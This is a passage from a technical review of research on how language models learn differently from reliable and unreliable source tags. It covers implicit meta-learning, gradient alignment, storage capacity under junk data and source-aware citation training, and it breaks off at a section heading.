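One result in the 2024 paper fits poorly with the claim in its title that models may learn "to trust more reliable sources". Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested definitions under a tag that had never appeared in stage 1. On direct name questions, the model internalized these definitions better than definitions under the reliable tag. If stage 1 had raised the model's trust in the reliable tag and lowered its trust in the unreliable one, the unknown tag should have fallen between them.

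The difference between the two familiar tags remains. The model saw both equally often in stage 1, and they differed only in whether their definitions agreed with the answers, so a tag's record affects how much the model later learns from it. But on name questions, the model did worse with both familiar tags than with a new one, and worst with the unreliable tag. This undermines the idea that a good record makes a model learn more than it otherwise would. It looks more like the model learned to discount the unreliable tag than to trust the reliable one.

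The comparison doesn't fully support even that reading, because the unknown and reliable tags differ in how familiar they are to the model as well as in track record. During 20 epochs of stage 1, the model may have learned to recall names from the tag and the alias together. A new kvrmto definition would then be easier to recall after "kvrmto bgn" than from a question that mentions only bgn. Stage 1 questions are also about attributes, never names, so training on them may have made the model better at using kvrmto definitions for attributes but worse at naming the person. Either effect would explain the unknown tag's high score without trust playing a part.

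A better control would be a third tag that appears in stage 1 as often as the other two and is right half the time. Because exposure would be equal, comparing the three tags would show whether the reliable tag gains, the unreliable tag loses, or both. The α = 0.5 runs don't provide this control because both of their tags are uninformative, so any comparison with a reliable tag has to be made between separately trained models. In their summary of the paper, Krasheninnikov and colleagues list as an open question how to distinguish implicit meta-learning from more "mundane" forms of generalization.

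### Work since 2024

Later researchers have discussed the result, but no independent group appears to have published a replication of the two-stage design with random tags. The closest test is an experiment with credible-looking documents by Slocum and colleagues, who cite implicit meta-learning as a reason for running it. Credibility made little difference in that experiment, but there was no equivalent of stage 1, so the finding is weak evidence about whether the effect replicates. It does suggest that pretraining alone doesn't produce a strong version of the effect.

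*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a new interpretation of the effect but no new evidence about it. Abduction means inferring a hypothesis that would explain what one has observed. Here the hypothesis is that a source is reliable, and the observations are training documents that follow from that source's statements. This describes the TechNews experiment and stage 1 well, since in both the untagged documents make sense if one source is usually right. Stage 2 contains no such documents, so the interpretation also requires the model to apply its earlier conclusion to new definitions while it learns them. If inferred reliability were all that mattered, the unknown tag should have scored between the other two on the name questions, but it scored above both.

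## Why training changes what is absorbed from each tag

After stage 1 of the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a new definition tagged kvrmto changes the model's later answers more than one tagged zpwlqe does. The proposed explanations differ over what state of the parameters causes this and why training would produce it, and several could be true together. Limited storage capacity is an unlikely cause, since a model with 2.8 billion parameters has ample room for 800 short definitions. In their July 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that they are "still not sure" how to explain the effect.

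### How a step on one document changes the loss on another

The loss on a document depends on every parameter in the model. Its gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Let g_D be the gradient for a definition, such as "kvrmto bgn Darwin", and g_Q the gradient for a question with its answer, such as "What did bgn do? Scientist". A step of plain gradient descent on the definition changes the parameters from θ to

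θ − η g_D,

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. If η is small enough that terms in η² don't matter, the loss on the question becomes

L_Q(θ − η g_D) ≈ L_Q(θ) − η (g_Q · g_D).

The inner product g_Q · g_D is the sum of the products of the two gradients, taken parameter by parameter. If it is positive, the step on the definition also lowers the loss on the question, even though the question was not in the batch, and if it is negative, the step raises that loss.

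The inner product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions. Cosine similarity removes the lengths:

cos(g_D, g_Q) = (g_D · g_Q) / (|g_D| |g_Q|).

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a model with only two parameters, suppose the gradient of the loss is g_D = (1, 2) on the definition and g_Q = (2, 1) on the question. Their inner product is 4 and their cosine similarity is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.01, a training step on the definition lowers the loss on the question by about 0.04.

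According to the gradient alignment hypothesis, stage 1 moves the model to a region of parameter space where the gradient of a kvrmto definition points in a similar direction to the gradients of questions about its alias. The gradients of zpwlqe definitions align less well with those of questions about their aliases. Training on definitions alone in stage 2 then improves answers about bgn more than answers about qwe.

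So far, the hypothesis mostly restates the result, because if small steps on kvrmto definitions improve the answers more, the gradients of those definitions must have larger inner products with the gradients of the questions. An explanation also requires a reason why stage 1 would produce this alignment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues look for one in research on meta-learning and on the side effects of training in small batches.

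### MAML and Reptile

Meta-learning algorithms train a model to learn quickly from later data. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced one of the best known, MAML, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). MAML takes a gradient step on some examples of a task, measures the loss on other examples of the same task, and then adjusts the parameters it started from so that this later loss would have been lower. With starting parameters φ, step size α, and losses L_A and L_B on the two sets of examples, it minimizes the average over tasks of

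L_B(φ − α ∇L_A(φ)).

This requires differentiating through the gradient step, which takes a lot of computation. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) proposed Reptile, an algorithm that needs less. It takes several ordinary gradient steps on one task, then moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the point those steps reached.

With one step per task, Reptile is just ordinary training on a mixture of tasks. With two or more steps, it also tends to align gradients. Suppose the model takes one step on a batch with loss L₁ and another on a batch with loss L₂. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two gradients at the starting point, and let H₁ and H₂ be the matrices of second derivatives. Because the model has already moved when it computes the gradient for the second batch, that gradient is approximately

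g₂ − α H₂ g₁.

Averaging the extra term over the two possible orders of the batches gives

−(α/2)(H₂ g₁ + H₁ g₂) = −(α/2) ∇(g₁ · g₂).

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term pushes the parameters towards values where g₁ · g₂ is larger. A step on either batch then reduces the loss on the other batch more. The same term appears in MAML, and in Nichol and colleagues' formulas for two steps it is four times as large there as in Reptile, relative to the ordinary gradient.

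They also give an example in which two networks make the same predictions but learn differently. Each task is to reproduce a sine wave with a random height and phase. The waves average to zero across tasks, so a network trained on the mixture does best by outputting zero everywhere. MAML and Reptile also produce networks that output roughly zero. But after 32 gradient steps on ten points from one wave, the Reptile network closely matches the whole wave. Stage 1 could similarly leave the model answering "King" for both bgn and qwe, but with parameters that respond differently to the two definitions.

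The parallel with Reptile is imperfect because Reptile takes its consecutive steps on a single task, while each batch of 256 documents in the tag experiment mixes many aliases, which are the closest thing it has to tasks. The alignment term still acts on a definition and its questions when they fall in different batches, but it also acts on far more pairs of unrelated documents.

### Why small batches might favour aligned gradients

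Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a related effect for ordinary training. Stochastic gradient descent updates the model on one small batch at a time instead of the whole dataset. They averaged the result of one pass through the data over all the possible orders of the batches. For small learning rates, the average path closely follows the one that infinitely small steps would take on a modified loss,

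C + (η/4)|∇C|² + (η/4B) · (N − B)/(N − 1) · Γ.

Here C is the ordinary loss on the whole dataset, N is the number of documents and B is the number in a batch. Γ is the average squared distance between each document's gradient and the mean gradient. Small-batch training therefore behaves as if it penalized differences between the documents' gradients. The penalty grows with the learning rate, shrinks as the batch gets larger, and disappears when the batch is the whole dataset.

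This could affect the two tags differently. In stage 1, a kvrmto definition is consistent with the answers to its questions, so their gradients can align. A zpwlqe definition names the wrong person, so a training step that makes the model more likely to answer according to it tends to raise the loss on its questions. This conflict shrinks if the model stops using such definitions to answer questions, and that change could carry over to new zpwlqe definitions.

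Smith and colleagues experimented with image classifiers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a learning rate too low for the penalty to matter much. Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly raised test accuracy. The explicit penalty worked best at a strength of 2⁻⁶, which was also the best learning rate for training without it, as the theory would suggest.

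Applying this theory to the tags requires some large extrapolations. The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch is small, which Smith and colleagues call an "extreme approximation". It also covers only plain gradient descent, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned their language models with Adafactor, an optimizer that rescales the updates to different parameters. Finally, if a model fits its training data perfectly, every document's gradient is zero and so is the penalty. The penalty therefore can't favour one perfect fit over another, although it may affect which one training reaches.

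### The gap in measured alignment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the alignment directly, on a model trained on stage 1 but not yet on stage 2. For each group of stage 2 aliases, they computed

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇Defᵢ, ∇QAᵢⱼ),

where n is the number of aliases in the group, k is the number of questions about each alias, and ρ is a measure of similarity between two gradients. In words, they compared each definition's gradient with the gradient of every question about the same alias, averaged over the questions, then averaged over the aliases. Each gradient covered all the model's parameters.

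Over ten random seeds, both the inner product and the cosine similarity were higher for definitions under the reliable tag. The paper plots the gap but does not state its size. Since the model had not yet trained on any of these definitions, the difference must have come from stage 1. Longer gradients can't fully explain it, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

The result was different for squared Euclidean distance. The distance between definition and question gradients was about the same for the two tags, or possibly larger for the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this is because the reliable-tag definitions had longer gradients. In the two-parameter example, doubling g_D from (1, 2) to (2, 4) doubles the benefit to the question but also raises the squared distance between the gradients from 2 to 9.

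This explains the measurement but leaves a problem for the hypothesis. The penalty in Smith and colleagues' theory is on squared distances, not on low cosine similarity. If small-batch training caused the difference between the tags by reducing that penalty, we would expect the reliable tag to have the smaller distances.

On stage 1 documents, all three measures did favour the reliable tag across five seeds. This is weaker evidence of meta-learning, because the wrong definitions in stage 1 contradict their own questions, and one would expect poorer alignment between those definitions and questions anyway.

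The measurement also lacks a comparison with questions about other people, so it is unclear whether the gradient of "kvrmto bgn Darwin" helps specifically with questions about bgn or with the question format in general. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted to compare all pairs of documents but could keep only a few gradients in memory because their models have more than a billion parameters. A random sample of mismatched pairs would be a less demanding control.

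*Retrievable Gradients* (2026) shows why that control matters. It describes a method that stores gradients computed from documents and applies the relevant ones to the model for a given task. Gradients from plain next-token training made the model's answers worse than using no gradients at all, for every model size and benchmark in the comparison. After explicit meta-learning, the gradients helped. The researchers then replaced the relevant gradients with random stored ones, and concluded that a gradient helps with the task in general as well as supplying specific facts. Ordinary training on a document evidently doesn't guarantee better answers about it, but a model can learn the alignment between documents and questions. These experiments used a purpose-built algorithm, so they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning has the same result.

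### Changing the batch size

If small batches cause the alignment, larger batches should weaken implicit meta-learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-1B to convergence on the documents from both stages together, with five seeds. The effect generally weakened as the batch size grew, on both ordinary questions and questions about names. With about 16,000 documents in a batch, nearly the whole training set, it almost disappeared.

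The direction is right, but performance on every group of aliases also fell at that batch size. A model that learns little from any definition can't show much difference between two kinds of definition. With about 16,800 documents, a batch size of 256 gives 66 updates per epoch, while a full batch gives one. Training until convergence reduces this problem, but a large-batch model can stop improving without learning what a small-batch model learns.

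The smallest batches don't clearly fit the theory either. At a fixed learning rate, the penalty on disagreement is about eight times as large with 32 documents in a batch as with 256, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that the trend may be starting to reverse at 32. The batch-size results are consistent with gradient alignment as a cause, but they would look much the same if large batches simply made the model worse at learning from definitions.

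### Storing both kinds of definition but looking up only one

According to the selective retrieval hypothesis, the tags affect which stored definitions the model uses when it answers a question. In stage 1, the model stores kvrmto and zpwlqe definitions slightly differently, if only because the tags are different strings. It learns that the stored kvrmto names help with questions, so it looks those up and ignores the others. In stage 2, it stores new definitions like earlier ones with the same tag. It then uses "Darwin" to answer questions about bgn but doesn't use "Curie" for questions about qwe.

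This fits the nearly equal training losses on the two kinds of definition. It also helps explain why the model relied on the tag over the answers about an alias when the tags were 95% reliable, since a lookup habit based on the tag would not use those answers.

However, the question contains only the alias, so to suppress "Curie" the model would need some internal trace of the tag that came with qwe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this trace with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Here the property is the tag under which the model learned an alias.

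The probes succeeded when the alias came before the tag but failed for the standard order of tag, alias and name, even though implicit meta-learning occurs with both orders. In their summary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that implicit meta-learning probably doesn't come from suppressing zpwlqe definitions at test time, and they call selective retrieval "wrong / incomplete as stated".

Left-to-right training explains the pattern in the probe results. Only a definition that begins "bgn kvrmto" trains the model to predict the tag from the alias, so that it can recall the tag when bgn appears later. The successful probes therefore show that the model can recall the tag after training on that word order, but not that it uses the tag to decide what to retrieve.

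A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The activations could contain the tag in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or at a position in the text that the probe didn't cover. Retrieval could also differ between the tags without any explicit trace of them. If stage 2 linked qwe to Curie more weakly than it linked bgn to Darwin, the model would fail to retrieve "Curie" for that reason alone. The failed probes count most strongly against the version of the hypothesis in which the model first identifies the tag and then blocks the answer.

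One result from the word-order experiments suggests that retrieval plays a role. When the tag came last, it couldn't affect how the model learned to predict the name, yet a gap on ordinary questions remained. Because the alias came before the tag, the model could have learned to recall the tag from the alias and discount the answer accordingly. The mechanism may differ between word orders.

### Tags that come to mean "is" and "isn't"

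Stage 1 may simply teach the model what the tags mean. Krasheninnikov and colleagues test this idea by translating the tags into ordinary words. If kvrmto means "is" and zpwlqe means "isn't", stage 2 consists of sentences such as "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe isn't Curie". A model that understood these sentences would have a reason to answer "Scientist" for bgn but not for qwe.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues find the account insufficient even if the translation is right. Training on "bgn is Darwin" or "qwe isn't Curie" lowers the loss on that sentence, but the stage 2 documents don't test whether the model also changes its answers to questions about either alias. A model could use both words correctly when they appear in a prompt and still respond to training on the two sentences in the same way. The researchers therefore regard the account as an interpretation of the result, because they doubt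 that it would have let anyone predict the effect in advance.

Some of their other findings are hard to reconcile with the model reading the tag as a literal "isn't". The wrong definitions in stage 1 made the model's answers slightly worse than no definition did. If the model had read "zpwlqe abc Socrates" as "abc isn't Socrates", it would have learned something true that hardly changed its answers, because it would have ruled out only one person in 4,000. The small network trained from scratch on numbers also showed the effect, even though it didn't know the words "true" and "false" and so couldn't connect them with its tags.

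A looser version, in which zpwlqe comes to mark statements not worth using, avoids these objections. But it nearly restates the finding, and it doesn't explain how a tag in a training document changes what the model learns from the rest of the document.

### Inferring that a source is reliable

*Out-of-Context Abduction* suggests, in a single paragraph, that the model infers a source's reliability as the best explanation of its training data. The paper's experiments test the general ability to make such inferences, but with chatbots rather than sources.

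The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always answers in German. They then gave the model a conversation containing German answers and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no examples. It failed to identify the other two chatbots from their behaviour, and GPT-4o mini showed no evidence of this ability, called out-of-context abduction, with any of the three. Out-of-context abduction is therefore an uncertain explanation for implicit meta-learning, which also appears in models with 1 billion parameters and in a much smaller network trained from scratch.

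Another experiment is closer to the tag result because it measures how earlier training affects later learning. Axolotl, another of the invented chatbots, uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more such words. A model that already knew the description of Axolotl reached an average of 50% vowel words after four rounds, while a model without it needed all seven. But the first model identified itself as Axolotl less and less often after the second round, and by the sixth it did so less often than before the rounds began. The researchers suggest that it may have been forgetting its earlier training. Whatever the cause, its use of vowel words did not match how often it identified itself as Axolotl, so a model's behaviour is not a safe guide to what it has inferred.

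The abduction account also does not easily explain the source-tag results in the 95% condition, where the model tended to follow the tag on name questions even when the answers about an alias suggested an exception.

The same paper proposes two ways a model might connect a behaviour to a chatbot. It could reason in steps, from the German answers to the description and from the description to the name. Or training could place the name and the description so close together in the model's internal representations that activating one activates the other. Only step-by-step reasoning would let the model answer a question such as "Which chatbot would not have written these replies?" The equivalent question for sources is which tag usually introduces wrong names. A correct answer would show that the model had learned each tag's record and could state it, but not that this knowledge causes the model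 to learn differently from each tag.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

To test gradient alignment, researchers could increase the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Smith and colleagues found that image classifiers reached similar test accuracy at different batch sizes when the ratio of the two stayed constant, as long as the batches were not too large. If their penalty also drives implicit meta-learning, the effect should persist under this change. Researchers could also train with very large batches and add the penalty to the loss explicitly, computed over small groups of documents. The result would be informative if the gap between the tags returned while the model's general accuracy stayed low. If both recovered together, the cause would remain unclear.

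Training with the explicit penalty took Smith and colleagues five to ten times as much compute. The small network trained on numbers would be a practical place to start, since one run takes about three hours on a single graphics processor. Replacing Adafactor with the plain gradient descent that the theory describes would also be easier in that network.

Reversing the tags after stage 2 could show whether they affect storage or retrieval. The model would train on new aliases for which zpwlqe definitions are right and kvrmto definitions are wrong, together with questions about those aliases. No document in this extra stage would mention qwe. If the model then began to answer "Scientist" for qwe, it must have already stored the link to Curie in a usable form but failed to retrieve it. If its answers about qwe did not improve, but it did learn well from new zpwlqe definitions, the earlier tag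 had probably limited what the model stored. To account for forgetting, a control group would need the same amount of extra training with unfamiliar tags.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest testing retrieval more directly by altering the model's activations so that it processes zpwlqe definitions as if they were kvrmto ones, or the reverse. Altering them only while the model answers questions would show whether the tag still matters then, and altering them only during stage 2 training would show whether the tag matters when the model learns the definition.

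## Storing more from a source marked as informative

In the two-stage experiment, both tags appeared equally often and the model had more than enough capacity to store every definition. But a pretraining corpus can hold far more facts than a model can store, and its sources differ in how often their facts recur. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a tag helps a model store recurring facts when most of its training text describes people who seldom reappear.

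The models had nearly the same design as GPT-2, a transformer OpenAI released in 2019, and were trained from random parameters on biographies of invented people. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program writes the biographies, choosing from 50 templates for each sentence every time, so a person's details recur but the wording changes. Each biography of a person counts as one exposure.

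### Bits of knowledge per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li measure storage with a capacity ratio, the bits of knowledge a model stores divided by its number of parameters. A fact with 200 equally likely values, such as the birth city, holds log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. There are also 67,200 possible birth dates, 300 universities, 100 fields of study, 263 employers and two pronouns. Multiplying all six counts gives about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of details, or 47.6 bits per person. The city of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

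For N people and a model with P parameters, the ratio is

R = (N/P) · [log₂ N₀ − ℓ_name/ln 2 + log₂ S₀ − ℓ_details/ln 2].

N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ is the number of possible sets of details. The two ℓ terms are the model's average losses on a person's name and on all of that person's details, and dividing by ln 2 converts them to bits. A model that guesses the details at random scores 0 bits for them, one that has stored them all scores 47.6, and one that has stored all but the birth date scores 31.6.

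A large model trained on facts about few people has a low ratio of stored bits to parameters because it runs out of facts to store. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore compare peak ratios, the highest that any of their models reached. Without junk, the peak was at least 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures and at least 2 after 1,000.

A model with 10 million parameters and a ratio of 1 would store 10 million bits, enough for the full details of about 210,000 people, not counting their names. At a ratio of 0.05, it would store the details of only about 10,500.

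*How much can language models memorize?* uses a different method and estimates a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, in a setting with nothing to generalize. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits. The junk-data results compare ratios computed in the same way, so they don't depend on which limit is right.

### Training on seven parts junk

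In the main junk experiment, one eighth of the training tokens are biographies of a fixed group of useful people. The rest are junk, biographies in the same format of people from a pool of 100 million. Training is eight times as long so that the useful people get their full number of exposures. Any loss of knowledge therefore comes from the junk and not from seeing the useful people less often.

| Other seven eighths of the text | Exposures per useful person | Capacity ratio for useful people, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
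| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool of 100 million people | 100 | Up to 20 times lower |
| Pool of 100 million people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| Pool of 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| Pool of 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| Pool of 100 million, special token before each useful biography | 100 | 2 times lower |
| Pool of 100 million, special token before each useful biography | 300 | Equal |
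| Pool of 1,000 people | 100 | Equal |

The special token has no meaning before training. At 100 exposures, it raises the amount the model stores about the useful people roughly tenfold.

The longer runs look better than they should because they are compared with a baseline of only 100 exposures. Without junk, 1,000 exposures give about 2 bits per parameter, so the model trained with junk for 1,000 exposures stores about 2.6 times less per parameter than the junk-free run of the same length. The run with the token and 300 exposures matches the baseline, but it takes 24 times as much training text.

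Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li generally tried more learning rates in settings where they expected the model to do badly, and they deliberately tuned the successful ones less.

They describe learning from the junk as negligible and say in a footnote that each junk person appears only 0.2 times when there are 200,000 useful people. That figure doesn't match the mixture, which has seven times as much junk as useful data. At 100 exposures each, 200,000 useful people account for 20 million biographies, so there are 140 million junk biographies. Spread over a pool of 100 million people, that is 1.4 appearances each. They seem to have left out the factor of seven. The average rises to 7 with 1 million useful people at 100 exposures, and to 14 with 200,000 useful people at 1,000 exposures.

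Many of the junk people therefore do recur, though far less often than the useful ones. The claim that the model learns little about them is still plausible, because their details amount to about 4.8 billion bits and a model with 10 million parameters could hold at most 20 million bits, or 0.4% of the total.

### Why a tag might help

The tag may let the model avoid using parameters to store facts that will hardly ever recur. Without the tag, the model can tell a useful biography from junk only by recognizing the name or using the surrounding text. If useful biographies are tagged, the model can recall their details and predict only the general pattern in untagged ones. This is an interpretation, since Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much the model stored but not how the tag changed its storage.

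Two of their other results fit this explanation. First, junk about only 1,000 people does no harm, even though it takes up just as much of the training text. The model can learn 1,000 people quickly, and the loss on their biographies then falls. With a pool of 100 million people, almost every junk biography contains details the model couldn't have predicted, so each one keeps pulling the parameters in a new direction. The harm seems to come from the junk's unpredictability, not its volume.

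Marking all the junk with its own token also works. The model evidently needs a way to distinguish junk from informative text, and the token can mark either one. Allen-Zhu and Li consider marking the junk less practical, because junk on the web comes from many different sites.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, offer a theory of how a model with limited capacity should divide it. They compare the problem to packing a knapsack. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. Storing one more bit about the patterns in ordinary web text also lowers the loss, but by less and less as the model learns more of them. The model should store a fact only if the fact appears often enough to beat this alternative. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as M^(−α), the lowest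 frequency at which a fact is worth storing is proportional to

1/M^(α+1).

Larger models can store rarer facts. In experiments that mixed invented biographies with real web text, Gu and colleagues found that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size. They measured an exponent of 1.15, close to the 1.28 that their theory predicts, so doubling a model's size lowers the threshold by a factor of about 2.2.

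Below the threshold, extra training hardly helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Removing some of the biographies worked better. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters on a mixture that included 1.28 million biographies, and the model recalled almost none. When they kept only half of the biographies, so that each appeared twice as often, accuracy rose to 37%.

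The knapsack theory can't explain the 20-fold loss on its own. In the run with 200,000 useful people, a useful person appears about 70 times as often as a junk person. An ideal learner would fill its capacity with useful people first, so the junk wouldn't reduce how much it stored about them. The loss must therefore come largely from the training process, which is consistent with the recovery at 300 exposures and beyond. On this reading, the tag mainly stops updates on junk from disturbing what the model is learning about useful people. Comparing the gradients of useful and junk biographies, with and without the tag, would test this.

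Work on larger models also suggests that the damage depends on how easily a model can separate the junk from the other text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, added junk to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The junk was either random strings of letters or real documents with the words shuffled. Both kinds hurt a model with 15 million parameters. The harm shrank with larger models and long training, and a model with 330 million parameters did better with most of the shuffled mixtures than without them.

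Mohri and colleagues suggest that shuffled text confuses small models more because it looks more like normal text. The junk biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li are an extreme case, since nothing in their format sets them apart. Mohri and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that different kinds of data stop interfering once a network has enough capacity, provided their inputs are completely distinct. A tag could help make the inputs distinct, although Mohri and colleagues don't test tags.

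These results don't overturn the 20-fold figure. Mohri and colleagues measured average loss on ordinary text, which could fall even if a model forgets many individual facts. They also estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token crawl would overtake training on a standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs to date.

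### Rare information and false information

In this experiment, a biography counts as junk because it appears rarely. The people are all invented, and a junk biography describes its person as accurately as a useful one does.

If a statement contains b bits that the model couldn't otherwise predict and appears n more times in training, storing it can reduce the total loss by up to n × b bits. Storing a product serial number that never appears again doesn't reduce the loss, even if the number is accurate.

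Suppose that, in the example with ten possible jobs, the two sources contradict each other, and the untagged answers match kvrmto three-quarters of the time and zpwlqe the rest. A model that ignores both sources averages a loss of 3.32 bits per answer. Storing only the kvrmto statements can reduce this to 1.60 bits, and storing both and weighting them three to one reduces it to 0.81. The less reliable source is still worth storing, provided that the model also learns how much weight to give it. The model does best to store nothing about a person who never reappears.

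The special-token experiment tests only whether a model stores information or ignores it. A tag that helps with this choice might not help the model decide between two answers, because the more frequent answer can be the less reliable one.

Some of the junk data may contradict the useful data. The junk pool of 100 million people uses 62.5% of the 160 million possible names. If Allen-Zhu and Li drew the two groups independently, most people in the useful data would share a name with someone in the junk data who has different details. They don't mention removing such namesakes. The conflict would be slight, though, because with 200,000 people in the useful data and 100 exposures to each, a junk namesake would appear only 1.4 times on average, compared with 100 times for the person in the useful data.

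Mohri and colleagues make the same distinction between irrelevant and false text. They expect a model to tolerate a great deal of irrelevant text, but to learn the wrong capital if enough documents state that "The capital of France is Copenhagen". They did not test this in their experiments. However, they ran a small search of Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects, and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting documents were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones in every subject. In astronomy, the averages were 2.03 supporting documents and 0.14 contradicting ones. These results are reassuring about textbook facts, but they provide little evidence about topics on which many sites repeat the same mistake.

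A modified version of the token experiment could separate frequency from reliability. Two tagged sources would describe the same people, with 100 exposures each, but disagree about their details. Untagged documents would support one source's version. If the model stored both versions equally well and gave them equal weight, it would be using the tags only to identify repeated information. If it favoured the supported version, it would also be using them to judge reliability.

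### From one token to web domains

Allen-Zhu and Li compare their special token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. They propose adding domain names to all pretraining text, and claim that models can then detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them. This claim is broader than their experiment supports. Their conference slides for *Physics of Language Models* also present the remedy as putting domain names before every paragraph.

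The experiment uses a single token that separates useful text from junk without error, but real domains contain both. Wikipedia has many pages on obscure subjects that hardly any other document mentions, and a low-quality site can contain facts that appear everywhere. A model would also have to learn the value of each domain separately, and many domains supply too few documents for that.

The token also marks a source that repeats its facts. Each person in the useful data appears at least 100 times, always behind the same token. An encyclopedia usually gives a fact in only one or a few articles, and most of the repetition is on other sites with other domain names. Sites that print the same claims on thousands of pages, such as an advertiser's, are closest to the experiment. Nothing in the result suggests that a model would store less from an advertiser than from an encyclopedia.

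Ordinary web text also competes for a model's capacity in a way that the junk biographies don't. The junk biographies are random, so once a model has learned their format, it can learn almost nothing more from them. Web text always has more patterns to learn, which is why the biographies in the experiments of Gu and colleagues could remain unlearned after thousands of exposures. If their theory is right, a domain name might help a model learn the facts above the frequency threshold sooner, but it would do little for those below it, because a tag doesn't make a fact more frequent.

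No independent group appears to have repeated the special-token experiment with many tags or with false statements. Researchers have pretrained models on documents preceded by their real web addresses, which tests the proposal more directly, but they did not control how accurate each site was.

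## Training a model to name the source of what it learned

A tag can change what a model stores even if the model cannot name the tag. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much more a model stored from tagged biographies, but did not test whether it could report which facts had come with the tag. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to make such reports, which they call source-aware training.

### From identifier to citation

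The researchers first insert a unique identifier into the text of each document. They then continue pretraining TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on these documents for 10 epochs. They use the ordinary next-token loss, so the model learns to predict the identifiers along with the rest of the text. Finally, they instruction-tune the model, which means fine-tuning it on example requests and answers, in this case 186,000 questions with cited answers. None of these questions come from the test documents, so the model has seen those documents' identifiers in pretraining but has never practised citing them.

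The BioCite corpus has 100,000 documents containing about 408,000 facts about invented people. Each document combines facts about two to four people, and each fact appears in only one document. The document about Lora Johnston, for example, has eight short sentences that give her employer, her birth date, and two facts about each of three other people. One of them, Marleigh Austin, works at SpaceX and studied in Arkansas. The correct response to "Where does Lora Johnston work?" is "Microsoft Teams", followed by bro-goo-aus-joh between two special markers.

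The main attribution score, Hits@1, is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model ranks the right identifier first.

Because the identifiers come from surnames, a model might guess them from the name in the question. Khalifa and colleagues compared the ten top-ranked identifiers for pairs of questions about people with the same surname. The average overlap (shared identifiers divided by all distinct identifiers in the two lists) was only 0.08. This rules out the possibility that the model uses only the surname, but it could still use the surname as a clue. In the two examples the paper prints, five of the six predicted identifiers contain the surname's first three letters. The surname alone does little to narrow down the document, though, because with 557 surnames and about three people per document, a typical surname occurs in more than 500 documents.

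### Where the identifier goes

The researchers compared several positions for the identifier. They also measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to see how much the training harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely tokens. The paper shows most of these results as graphs, so their ranking is clearer than their exact values.

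| Position of the identifier | Citing test documents | Perplexity on ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not possible | Rises during training; the baseline for the other rows |
| Before the first sentence | Poor | Very high |
| After the last sentence | Poor | Same pretraining as the next row |
| After the last sentence, and the model recites before citing | Reasonable | Above the baseline, but well below the last row |
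| After every sentence | Good | Worst |

Putting the identifier at the start of a document trains the model to go from identifier to text, while the test requires the opposite. A similar mismatch underlies the reversal curse. With the identifier at the start, the model also answered the questions much less accurately. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recall facts after seeing an identifier, which the test questions don't include.

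Putting the identifier at the end of a document trains the model to predict the source from the text, as the test requires, but the model still fails to name the source. In pretraining, it predicts the identifier after reading the whole document, whereas a test question and its answer provide only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence ties it more closely to individual facts. It also raised the share of correct answers to 88.8%, from 80.9% without identifiers.

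The reciting variant, which the researchers call chain-of-thought attribution, avoids the problem by having the model recite text from the document before giving its identifier. Asked where Joslyn Valdez studied, the model answers "Harvard University", continues with the document's next sentence, about Ellie Kemp's career at Apple and Oracle, and then gives the identifier. This recreates the context in which the model learned the identifier. Khalifa and colleagues consider this variant the best compromise between citation and perplexity, although its longer outputs require more computation in both training and answering.

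### Why shuffled copies help

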